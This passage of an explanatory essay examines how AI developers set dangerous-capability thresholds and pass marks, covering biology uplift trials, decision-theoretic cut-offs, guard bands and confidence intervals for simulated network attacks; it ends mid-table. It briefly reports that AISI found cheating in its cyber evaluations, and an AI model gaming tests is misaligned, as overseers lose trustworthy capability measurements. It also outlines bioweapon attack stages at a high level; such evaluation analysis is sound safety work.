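The model estimates marginal risk, the risk added relative to a chosen baseline. Nuclear criteria work similarly, since a plant's accident risk would not exist without the plant. For AI, people disagree about whether the baseline should include other companies' models.

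The estimated harm depends heavily on which AI models attackers already have. Compared with a world without AI, a model like Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion a year under the central assumptions. It adds $18 billion if attackers already have a model that never completes the simulated attack, and $12 billion if they already have GPT-5.5.

The case for including rivals' models is that a developer controls only its own decisions. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model prevents little harm and forgoes its benefits. Anthropic used a related argument when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. If careful companies paused alone, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). GovAI's *Anthropic’s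 RSP v3.0* found that, on balance, it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but said the overall effect would depend partly on how other companies react.

Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk relative to competitors, standards could weaken across the industry. If ten companies in turn release models that each add 5% to the existing risk, each can call its contribution small, but together they raise the risk by 63%. Two companies could also cite each other's releases to justify their own, even if neither would have released first.

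OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes conditions meant to limit this. The company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions rule out copying the weakest competitor, but they let OpenAI decide what counts as a meaningful increase, and it might not count a 5% increase.

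A fixed baseline prevents the gradual rise. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses one, comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. But as better tools spread, that comparison becomes less useful for judging what withholding one more model would achieve. A company could report the risk relative to both a fixed year and what attackers have now. The first figure should be compared with a tolerable level of harm, because victims suffer the total harm, whichever company added the last part.

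### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that they could not justify a number. For cybercrime, analysts can at least use incident records to catch a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that analysts cannot observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate these quantities, but nobody can check the estimates against outcomes.

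The paper breaks an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. AI models already help a great deal with planning, where the main barrier is information. The paper argues that this may not raise the real risk much while physical obstacles and the need for hands-on laboratory skill still block the other stages.

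The strength of that argument depends on how hard planning is without AI, as well as on how hard the later stages are. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of planning an attack properly and then a 1% chance of completing the rest, for an overall chance of 0.5%. A model that made good planning certain would raise the overall chance to 1%. That increase is small in absolute terms, but it doubles the expected number of deaths. If the novice already had a 90% chance of planning properly, even perfect help with planning could increase expected deaths by only a ninth.

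Some stages also offer several routes. If an attacker could acquire a pathogen in three independent ways, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 27%. Counting only one route would underestimate the attacker's chance of success at that stage. Anterola and colleagues add that laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are weakening some of the later barriers.

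Existing tests do not settle these questions. In a study for RAND, a research organisation, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) compared attack plans from teams with and without AI assistance and found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were. The models tested are now out of date, and the study scored whole plans, so it does not estimate the chance of success at each stage. In Anthropic's more recent trials with experts, participants' protocol scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the threshold of 2 that the company had set in advance. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the apparent rise and fall may be noise.

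According to Anterola and colleagues, there is no test that covers a whole attack, that several companies have validated and that models have not already mastered. They also want experts to estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. For now, they only describe the threshold they would set if they had those estimates.

### Measuring AI research by its speed

The same paper does not estimate harm for AI systems that automate AI research. The danger is indirect, because faster progress could leave defenders less time to prepare for every other risk and make new models harder to understand and control. There is no history from which to estimate attempts, success rates or damage. However, the three companies already describe this threshold in terms of how fast AI improves.

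Anterola and colleagues propose that a model crosses the threshold if it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's wording, since a fifth of the time means five times the speed. They take "several months" to mean three, which makes it match Anthropic's doubling over a year in one respect:

- Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months of extra progress
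- OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months of extra progress

The match assumes that both companies start from the same normal rate, and even then the thresholds aren't interchangeable. A year at three times the normal rate would produce two extra years of progress and exceed Anthropic's doubling, but it would not reach fivefold speed. The paper deliberately uses the less demanding version as a minimum that all three companies have implicitly accepted.

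The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a measure of the speed of AI progress. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. That is about 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16.4 points a year for Anthropic's models. The ratio is above two but well below five. However, Anthropic's threshold refers to a full year's progress and requires automation to be a plausible cause.

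The index cannot show whether automated research caused fast progress, since a company that bought far more computing power might improve just as quickly without it. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually fast progress could justify extra precautions whatever caused it, because the other risks would grow faster too. They also insist that the baseline trend come from a fixed period, because if it kept including the latest models, a steady acceleration could raise the trend along with the score and never trigger the threshold.

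A threshold on speed also reacts late. The jump to a new model happens before that model can help with research, so the score reflects what earlier systems and human researchers achieved. If the new model is much better at research, its effect will appear only in its successors. If progress is measured by release dates, a company can also make its progress look slower by delaying a release while it uses the model internally. The paper favors using the date a model became available inside the company, but outsiders often cannot learn that date without an audit.

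## From a capability threshold to a pass mark on a test

A capability threshold such as "gives significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds" has no units, but a test produces a number, so someone has to decide which scores count as over the threshold. Most safety policies leave that decision for later. The research organisation METR compared twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and singled out only xAI's and Magic's as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft defended its qualitative thresholds as more flexible while people are still learning how to assess these risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, however, calls for companies to set measurable risk tiers.

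### Where pass marks come from

Anthropic publishes many of its pass marks in system cards, the documents it releases with each model. The table shows six pass marks that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

| Test | Pass mark | Where the mark came from | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 22.1% | Average score of human experts | Over the mark |
| Questions about biological weapons | As good as experts, or better, on 27 of 33 | Answers from experts in 2024 | 17 of 33 |
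| Two long tasks on acquiring a pathogen | Below 50% rules danger out, above 80% rules it in | Not stated | 83% and 72% |
| Trial of planning an attack with and without the model | 2.8 times the control group's score or less is acceptable, 5 times is a significant added risk | Anthropic's analysis of the threat | 2.53 times |
| Software problems that take over an hour | 50% of 42 problems | Work expected of a junior engineer | 40% |
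| Removing near-duplicate lines from a file | 20% of attempts succeed | Judged a first step towards longer projects | 33% |

Anthropic set the virology mark at a human baseline, the 22.1% that experts averaged on the questions. This makes the score easy to interpret, but the baseline doesn't show how much virology someone needs to know to cause harm.

A baseline can also be stricter or looser than it looks. If the 33 weapons questions compare the model with a typical expert, a model exactly as good as that expert should match or beat the expert on roughly half of them. Opus 4 did so on 17, which is 52%. Anthropic called this well below the threshold of concern, because its mark required 27. A mark that high would flag only a model much better than the experts, although the test was supposed to represent a novice with AI help. (Anthropic also warned that human grading made the scores unreliable.)

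Another method is to ask experts for the minimum skill that a harmful act requires. Anthropic applied it to security exercises in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a practice program. It reasoned that a model without these skills would be unlikely to run an attack alone or help an expert much, since real systems are more complex and frequently updated (quoted in Stein-Perlman, 2025, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*). A test of whether models could design DNA that evades gene-synthesis companies' screening followed the same logic. A usable design has to assemble correctly and get past the screening, and each model managed only one of the two. This reasoning fails if an attacker doesn't need the skill being tested.

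Trials with people come closer to what the threshold describes. In an uplift trial, researchers compare people who have the model with people who don't. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with running such a trial.

To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (1.70 times the control score), and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% (2.53 times). Every participant still made at least one mistake serious enough to count as a critical failure.

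Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that multiplying success by 5, or raising it by 0.8 in absolute terms, would add significant risk, while a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. A written plan is a weak proxy for a real attempt, which also takes materials, persistence and laboratory skill. Anthropic still used similar figures for the trial, to be conservative, but did not show how it arrived at them.

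No model could have reached the upper figure. The control group scored 25%, so a perfect score would be only four times as high, and an absolute gain of 0.8 would mean a score of 105%. The lower figure was reachable with a score of 70%, but whether a model reached it depended heavily on the control group's average. If that average had been 22.5%, Opus 4 would have been at exactly 2.8, and Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points either side of the average. Stein-Perlman calls the thresholds for this trial and for the 33 weapons questions "absurd".

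The easiest method is to compare a new model with an old one. If the old model was safely below the threshold and the new one is no better at the relevant tasks, the new one should be below it too. This argument is only as strong as the evidence that the old model was safely below the threshold. Anthropic used this argument in July 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Claude Mythos 5 and gave Opus 5 the safeguards Anthropic already used for another model.

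OpenAI would like a measure that every company could use. Its leaders proposed setting limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its model crossed a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

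Whatever method developers use to set the mark, they also have to specify how to count attempts. On a set of unusual biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but it scored 81% when graders counted the best of 30 answers to each question. With a mark of 60%, the model would be flagged only if graders counted the best of 30. Anthropic used the average because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right, but it counted the best of five for the pathogen tasks in the table.

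### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Most of these tests are rule-out tests, which can show only that a model is below a threshold. Developers make them easy enough that any dangerous model should do well, so a poor score is reassuring. A good score proves little, because many harmless models may also do well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that once a model passes the mark, the test can no longer help rule the capability out, but that passing does not show the model has it.

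A rule-in test has to be hard and realistic enough that only a dangerous model would pass. Anthropic writes that such tests are much more complex to run and usually involve trials with people. A poor score is weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous model might also fail.

The pathogen tasks have a rule-out mark of 50% and a rule-in mark of 80%, and Anthropic runs further tests on models that score in between. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the two tasks, and Anthropic cleared it partly on other evidence, including the trial and the opinion of Deloitte's experts. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, above the rule-in mark, but Anthropic still didn't conclude that the model was over the capability threshold. Anthropic explains in its later card that a rule-in result doesn't decide the matter automatically. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy,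 decide after considering all the evidence.

### Weighing false alarms against false passes

How sure does a developer have to be before it clears a model? Decision theory gives a standard answer. Let p be the probability that the model is really over the capability threshold. If the developer adds safeguards, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. If it clears the model, the expected cost is p × the cost of a false pass. Adding safeguards is cheaper when

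p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a false pass)

The formula compares the extra harm caused by each kind of wrong choice, and it assumes that the safeguards work. If a false pass is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. If it is 9 times as bad, the cut-off is 10%. Someone still has to judge how bad a biological attack is compared with a delayed product, but the formula turns that judgement into a probability that others can question.

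A good test may not get a model under a 1% cut-off. Suppose that experts put the chance that a new model is over the threshold at 10% before testing. The test flags 80% of models that are over and, wrongly, 10% of models that are under. Out of 1,000 such models:

- 100 are over the threshold. The test flags 80 and misses 20.
- 900 are under it. The test flags 90 and clears 810.

Of the 830 models with a clear result, 20 (about 2.4%) are dangerous. That is well below 10% but still above 1%, so the developer should add safeguards even if the test finds nothing. It would do the same after a bad result, so this test can't change the decision.

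A lower pass mark might help. If it raises the detection rate to 95% and the false alarm rate to 30%, 5 dangerous models and 630 harmless ones are cleared. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous then falls to about 0.8%, which is under the cut-off. The next table compares the weighted error totals for the 1,000 models, counting 1 for each false alarm and 99 for each false pass.

| Policy | False passes | False alarms | Total cost |
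|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards to every model | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Trust the test with its original mark | 20 | 90 | 2,070 |
| Trust the test with the lower mark | 5 | 270 | 765 |

Trusting the test with the original mark leads to more than twice the loss of ignoring it. The lower mark triples the number of false alarms but still leads to the smallest loss of the three policies.

A second test could have the same effect if its errors were independent of the first test's. If another test of the original quality also cleared the model, the probability would fall from 2.4% to about 0.5%. But two written biology tests could both miss a dangerous model for the same reason, such as the testers giving it poor tools each time. The second result would then lower the probability much less.

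A bad result on a rule-in test is strong evidence of danger, but a good result is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a very hard test flags 30% of the dangerous models and 1% of the harmless ones. Of the 39 models it flags, 30 are dangerous, or 77%. Of the 961 it doesn't flag, 70 are dangerous, or about 7%, which is only slightly below the initial 10%.

Nobody knows these rates, because testers have no models whose ability is already known to measure them on. A developer has to estimate the detection rate from expert opinion, and the result can be sensitive to that estimate. With a 10% false alarm rate and a 10% prior probability that a model is dangerous, the original test would clear a model at the 1% cut-off only if it detected at least 92% of dangerous models.

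### Alert thresholds and buffers

Even with a correct pass mark, a company may learn too late that a model has reached a capability threshold, because it tests at intervals and needs time to build safeguards after a bad result. Google DeepMind therefore sets alert thresholds below the capability threshold. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyber attacks. Google did not classify the model as having reached the capability threshold, but it thought a revision might do so within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

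Anthropic's checkpoint for software engineering had a similar purpose. A model would be able to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours long before it could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic aimed to have stricter security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model could do such tasks. The two software marks in the table above belong to this checkpoint.

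An alert should be far enough below the capability threshold that safeguards are ready before a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer believes that a model scoring 60% on a test would be over the threshold. Scores have been rising by 3 points a month, the developer tests every three months, and it needs two months to put safeguards in place. A model just under the alert at one test could gain 15 points in the five months before the safeguards are ready, so the alert should be at 45% or lower. If scores rose twice as fast, the gap between the alert and the threshold would have to be 30 points.

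This 15-point buffer covers only future progress, so the developer must add a separate allowance for error in the score. Newman and colleagues recommend safety margins for uncertainty in general, and want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds.

### When tests stop being useful

Models improve so quickly that a rule-out test may stay useful for only one or two releases. Testers call a test saturated when every new model scores above the pass mark. By May 2025, the virology questions and the task of removing duplicate lines were both saturated. Even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts' average on the virology questions.

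In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 became the first model to exceed the lower marks on all six tasks in a computational biology set. Opus 4 had been clearly below them on four. Anthropic concluded that its automated tests could no longer rule out its then-current upper biological threshold, which concerned help for state programmes. Most of its automated tests of AI research could no longer rule out the relevant threshold either. In one of these tests, the model had to speed up a piece of software. The mark was a 300-fold speed-up, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental set of tools.

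When a test is saturated, the developer can write a harder one, raise the pass mark on the old one, rely on other evidence, or treat the model as over the threshold. Anthropic did some of each. For biology, it relied mainly on expert opinion and two trials with people.

In one of these trials, experts had to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had registered a mark of fewer than 4.5 failures on average. It lowered this to fewer than 1.8, saying that further analysis and expert advice had shown the lower number to better represent the obstacles people meet in carrying out a protocol. Participants with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the model did not reach the threshold under either mark. But a future model will have to help people much more to reach the threshold under the new mark than under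 the old one.

For AI research, Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five, some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent. It found that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or grown more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as 0 of 16.

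The five may well have misunderstood the question, but Anthropic describes no similar check on the other eleven. Checking only the five positive answers could only lower the number of positive answers. Anthropic also hadn't set a pass mark for the survey in advance. It only broadly expected that a model over the threshold would get many positive answers, and it is unclear whether five of 16 would have counted as "many".

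### Precautionary designations

Anthropic's policy in 2025 required the company to apply stricter safeguards unless it had established that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Opus 4's factor of 2.53 in the attack-planning trial was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger. It released the model with the stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, although it had not determined that the model needed them.

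One of its reasons was that it could test and improve the safeguards before they became essential. It could also remove them if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. A false alarm would have had fairly minor drawbacks, because the new filters blocked a narrow class of content about weapons, used a moderate amount of computing power, and only occasionally interfered with legitimate questions. The cost formula justifies a low cut-off when the safeguards' drawbacks are this small.

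OpenAI's precautions for Astra were more expensive. After the company found on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level, it extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with software tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, and many Astra training and testing jobs stayed on hold until OpenAI had upgraded their environments. (OpenAI was also responding to a security incident in July, so not all of this cost came from the doubt about Astra.)

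On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI still described its evidence as preliminary. By 1 September it had run more evaluations, and in *Path to Astra* it designated the model Critical, the first to reach that level. If OpenAI had waited for this finding, it would have run a model that was over the threshold for more than three weeks without the extra protection. One case doesn't establish how often precautionary designations are right, and at a cut-off of 1% most should be false alarms.

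If a company must act whenever it can't rule out danger, its decisions depend on how much doubt it tolerates. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It did not make a precautionary designation this time. The decision could be consistent with the one about Opus 4 if the extra safeguards would have been more burdensome or the doubt was smaller. Outsiders can't check this unless the company states the probability of danger at which it would act.

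### Borderline results in metrology and medicine

Metrologists, who study measurement, have an agreed way to state when a measurement is too close to a limit. They describe it in JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from a joint committee of international measurement organisations. An inspector deciding whether to accept a part moves the acceptance limit away from the specified limit by a distance called a guard band.

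Suppose a part may be at most 20.0 mm long, and the standard uncertainty of the measurement is 0.1 mm. A common guard band is twice that, or 0.2 mm, so the inspector accepts only parts that measure 19.8 mm or less. If the errors are normally distributed and the inspector knows little else about the part, one that measures exactly 19.8 mm has about a 2.3% chance of being too long. The allowance below a nuclear plant's analytical limit serves the same purpose.

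The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. If the speed limit is 100 km/h, the police might fine only drivers whose measured speed is over 107, so that they almost never fine someone who wasn't speeding. The choice of side depends on who should bear the risk of an error. A guard band on a rule-out mark protects the public from false passes, while one on a rule-in mark protects the developer from false alarms. Anthropic's zone between 50% and 80% works like a pair of guard bands around a limit, although Anthropic never specified that limit.

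Anthropic's decisions in May 2025 also imply a guard band for the attack-planning trial. Anthropic didn't clear Opus 4 at 2.53 but did clear Sonnet 4 at 1.70. If the trial had been the only evidence, the guard band below 2.8 would have been more than 0.27 but no more than 1.10 wide. If Anthropic had published the width beforehand, readers could have applied it to both models.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research later had a similar problem. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 refers to a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed this threshold. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for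 a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in ability. With a mark of 2, any guard band wider than 0.1 would have prevented Anthropic from clearing a model at 1.9.

Before a trial meant to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one, medical researchers fix a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept. Suppose the old drug cures 80% of patients and the margin is 5 percentage points. In the trial, the new drug cures 78%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 points worse to 2 points better. The new drug fails because the interval includes losses larger than 5 points. The margin has to be fixed in advance because a company that had seen these results could choose a margin of 7 points and pass.

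The rule also prevents the common mistake of concluding that two things are equal because a test found no significant difference between them. The two drugs in the example do not differ significantly, but a small trial can miss a large difference. Anthropic cited a result of this kind for Opus 4.6. In a creative biology trial with twenty biologists, those who had the model did about twice as well as those who didn't. Anthropic found no significant difference between people who used Opus 4.6 and people who had used its predecessor. To show that the new model was not much more dangerous, Anthropic would have needed to set a margin in advance and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference was inside it.

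Researchers often set the margin at half of the old drug's benefit over no treatment. This limits the loss to patients in a single comparison, but losses can add up if each new drug becomes the standard for the next, an effect medical statisticians call biocreep. Suppose that 70% of patients recover without treatment and 80% recover with the original drug. If each of the next three drugs is 4 points worse than the one before it, the recovery rate falls to 68%, and the third new drug is worse than no treatment.

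Comparisons between AI models can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic cleared Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5, which it had cleared with some difficulty the month before. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. Over many models, modest differences could add up to cross the threshold without any single comparison showing it. Anthropic called this "frog-boiling" in the card for Opus 4, and declined to treat comparisons on its creative biology questions as strong evidence. It also checked Opus 5.5 for weaknesses it had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and several had not improved. This check is a better safeguard, as long as the list of weaknesses stays the same from one model to the next.

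### What score would change the conclusion

Stein-Perlman mainly criticizes companies for reporting scores that look high, declaring the model safe and seldom explaining what would have changed their minds. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three biology tests and did well enough on a fourth for OpenAI to call it nearly saturated. The company concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats, without saying how it knew that they could not already do so. For cyber attacks, it cited insufficient success in professional-level security exercises, although one of its systems had solved 70% of them. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison.

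Stein-Perlman also complains that companies are inconsistent about which tests count. Anthropic had said that a set of laboratory biology questions was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. For its next models, it reported only that they scored below the threshold on those questions.

Mowshowitz made a similar criticism a year and a half later. For Mythos 5.2, graders estimated it would take 15 working days to reproduce the participants' biology reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Most participants thought they could not have finished in time without it. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed the model was below the threshold for novel weapons, but wanted to know what kind of higher number would have put it over.

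Developers have reasons not to rely on a single number. Anthropic treats the marks on individual tests as reference points, partly because no test covers everything a threshold describes. For example, replacing a junior researcher takes weeks of coherent work with colleagues, while the automated tests consist of much shorter tasks. Anthropic also thinks studying how models affect its own staff could be more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks. Under a rigid rule, Anthropic would have had to declare Opus 4.6 over the threshold because it saturated a few tests, though none of them was designed to show that.

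These are good reasons to consider several kinds of evidence together, but a company can do that and still commit itself in advance, as Anthropic did for the creative biology trial. It preregistered that it would look for a significant difference between the groups with and without the model, and for at least some participants who fully succeeded at the task. The people with Opus 4.6 scored about twice as high as the others, but the graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Readers can see that the model did not meet the second condition, even if they disagree with that condition.

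## Random error and what a small number of runs can show

A score may fall on the safe side of a threshold by luck. On a multiple-choice test with several hundred questions, luck usually moves the score by only a few points. But the tests that most resemble real harm are long simulated attacks, which testers often run only about ten times per model.

### When a model never succeeds

Suppose a model fails a task in all ten runs. If its real chance of success were 20% per run, it would still fail all ten about 11% of the time, so the result does not rule out 20%. If the chance were 30%, it would fail all ten only about 3% of the time.

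To find the exact bound, let p be the chance of success in each run, and assume that the runs are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)
- upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a success | Upper 95% bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
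| 299 | 1% |
| About 30,000 | 0.01% |

For large n, the bound is close to 3 ÷ n, so halving it takes twice as many runs. The usual standard error formula, √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), doesn't work here because it gives an error of zero when there are no successes. That would wrongly imply that a model that failed ten times can never succeed.

The bound applies to a single attempt, and an attacker may be able to make many. At a 5% success rate, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

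### Ten attempts on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack without human help. The network has about 20 computers, and the attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the network is an easier target than many real ones because it has no active defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network.

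AISI usually gives each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. A larger budget would probably raise the scores. The next table gives the number of complete attacks, each with an exact 95% interval for the success rate. The lower end is the success rate at which a result this good or better would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would occur 2.5% of the time.

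| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.25% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5, lower published count | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, higher published count | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

With no successes, the upper end is 31% instead of 26% because the interval is two-sided. A developer who only wants to rule out a high success rate can use the one-sided upper bound of 26%.

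Ten runs are enough to reveal a very large difference. If Opus 4.6 and the later Mythos Preview had the same success rate, a gap as wide as 0 to 6 successes would appear only about 1% of the time. But a gap as wide as 3 to 6 would appear about 37% of the time if the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same rate. AISI had other reasons to consider the later version stronger, including its success on a second network that the earlier version had failed to complete.

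The published counts for GPT-5.5 also differ. Anterola and colleagues give 2 of 10, citing OpenAI's system card, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives 3 of 10. AISI attributes the change in the Mythos Preview count to a newer version of the model but does not explain the GPT-5.5 difference. If the counts come from two separate sets of runs, random error may account for it. For a model with a true success rate of 25%, two sets of ten runs would give different counts about four times in five. Pooling the two reported sets would give 5 successes in 20 runs and an interval from 9% to 49%.

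The counts also leave out how far each failed attack got. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and the much older GPT-4o, with a tenth of the token budget, completed 1.7, but both score zero. Once a model can complete most of the steps, small improvements can also raise its score quickly. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would complete the attack in 3% of runs. At 95% per step, it would complete the attack in 19% of runs, and at 98%, in 52%.

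### Newer models and a harder network

By the summer of 2026, more models could complete the attack. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded in one of ten runs in UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Four closed models had already succeeded, the best two in 6 and 7 of ten runs. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the network, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

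AISI has since built Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

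Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, since the 95% interval is 74% to 100% for 12 successes in 12 runs and 72% to 100% for 11 in 11. GPT-6 Astra had only 11 complete runs because an infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth. If AISI had counted that run as a failure, the lower end of the interval would have fallen to 62%, so testers should decide in advance how to treat interrupted runs. The intervals also don't account for a setup error that gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

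### A trigger that any success sets off

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards for a model once its rate of complete attacks on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. The testers would fix the number of runs, the token budget and the software around the model in advance. They would then compute the lower end of the exact confidence interval, and the model would need the stronger safeguards if that bound was above zero. The paper uses a confidence bound so that the decision doesn't depend on a single noisy run.

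But a single success always puts the lower end above zero, however many other runs fail, because a model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed. For one success in n runs, the lower end is 1 − 0.975^(1/n), which is 0.25% for ten runs and 0.0025% for a thousand. Any model with at least one completion therefore meets the rule, including Kimi K3.

"At least one completion" is still a reasonable rule. One genuine success proves that the model can do the task, and anyone can check whether it happened. The paper's argument that a yes-or-no boundary is harder to dispute than a chosen percentage also applies to the simpler wording. The success has to be genuine, though, and a confidence bound doesn't protect against a run that testers scored wrongly. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

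The rule also depends heavily on how many runs the testers choose. The table shows the chance that a model sets off the trigger.

| True success rate | 10 runs | 59 runs | 299 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

Fixing the number of runs in advance stops testers from quitting while the result is favourable, but a developer who wanted to avoid the trigger could still comply by committing to only five runs. The rule therefore also needs to specify the number. With ten runs, a model that succeeds a tenth of the time would avoid the trigger about a third of the time.

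The same paper lists the success rate as "< 0.05" for models with no completions in ten runs. Ten runs cannot support this, because a model with a true rate of 5% would fail all ten about 60% of the time. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is 26%, and showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 runs without a success. The paper's 15 failures for Claude Opus 4.5 would give a bound of 18%, but AISI reported in April that only five of its runs with that model had gone beyond 10 million tokens. Five failures at the full budget give a bound of 45%.

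### Rules with a limit above zero

A confidence bound becomes useful when the limit is above zero. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model completes the attack less than 5% of the time. It could require the upper 95% bound to be below 5%, so the model would pass with no completions in 59 runs, one in 93, or two in 124. Each of these rules passes a model with a true completion rate of 5% no more than 5% of the time. They differ in how often they fail a model whose true rate is well below the limit.

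| Runs | Completions allowed | Chance of passing a model with a true rate of 1% |
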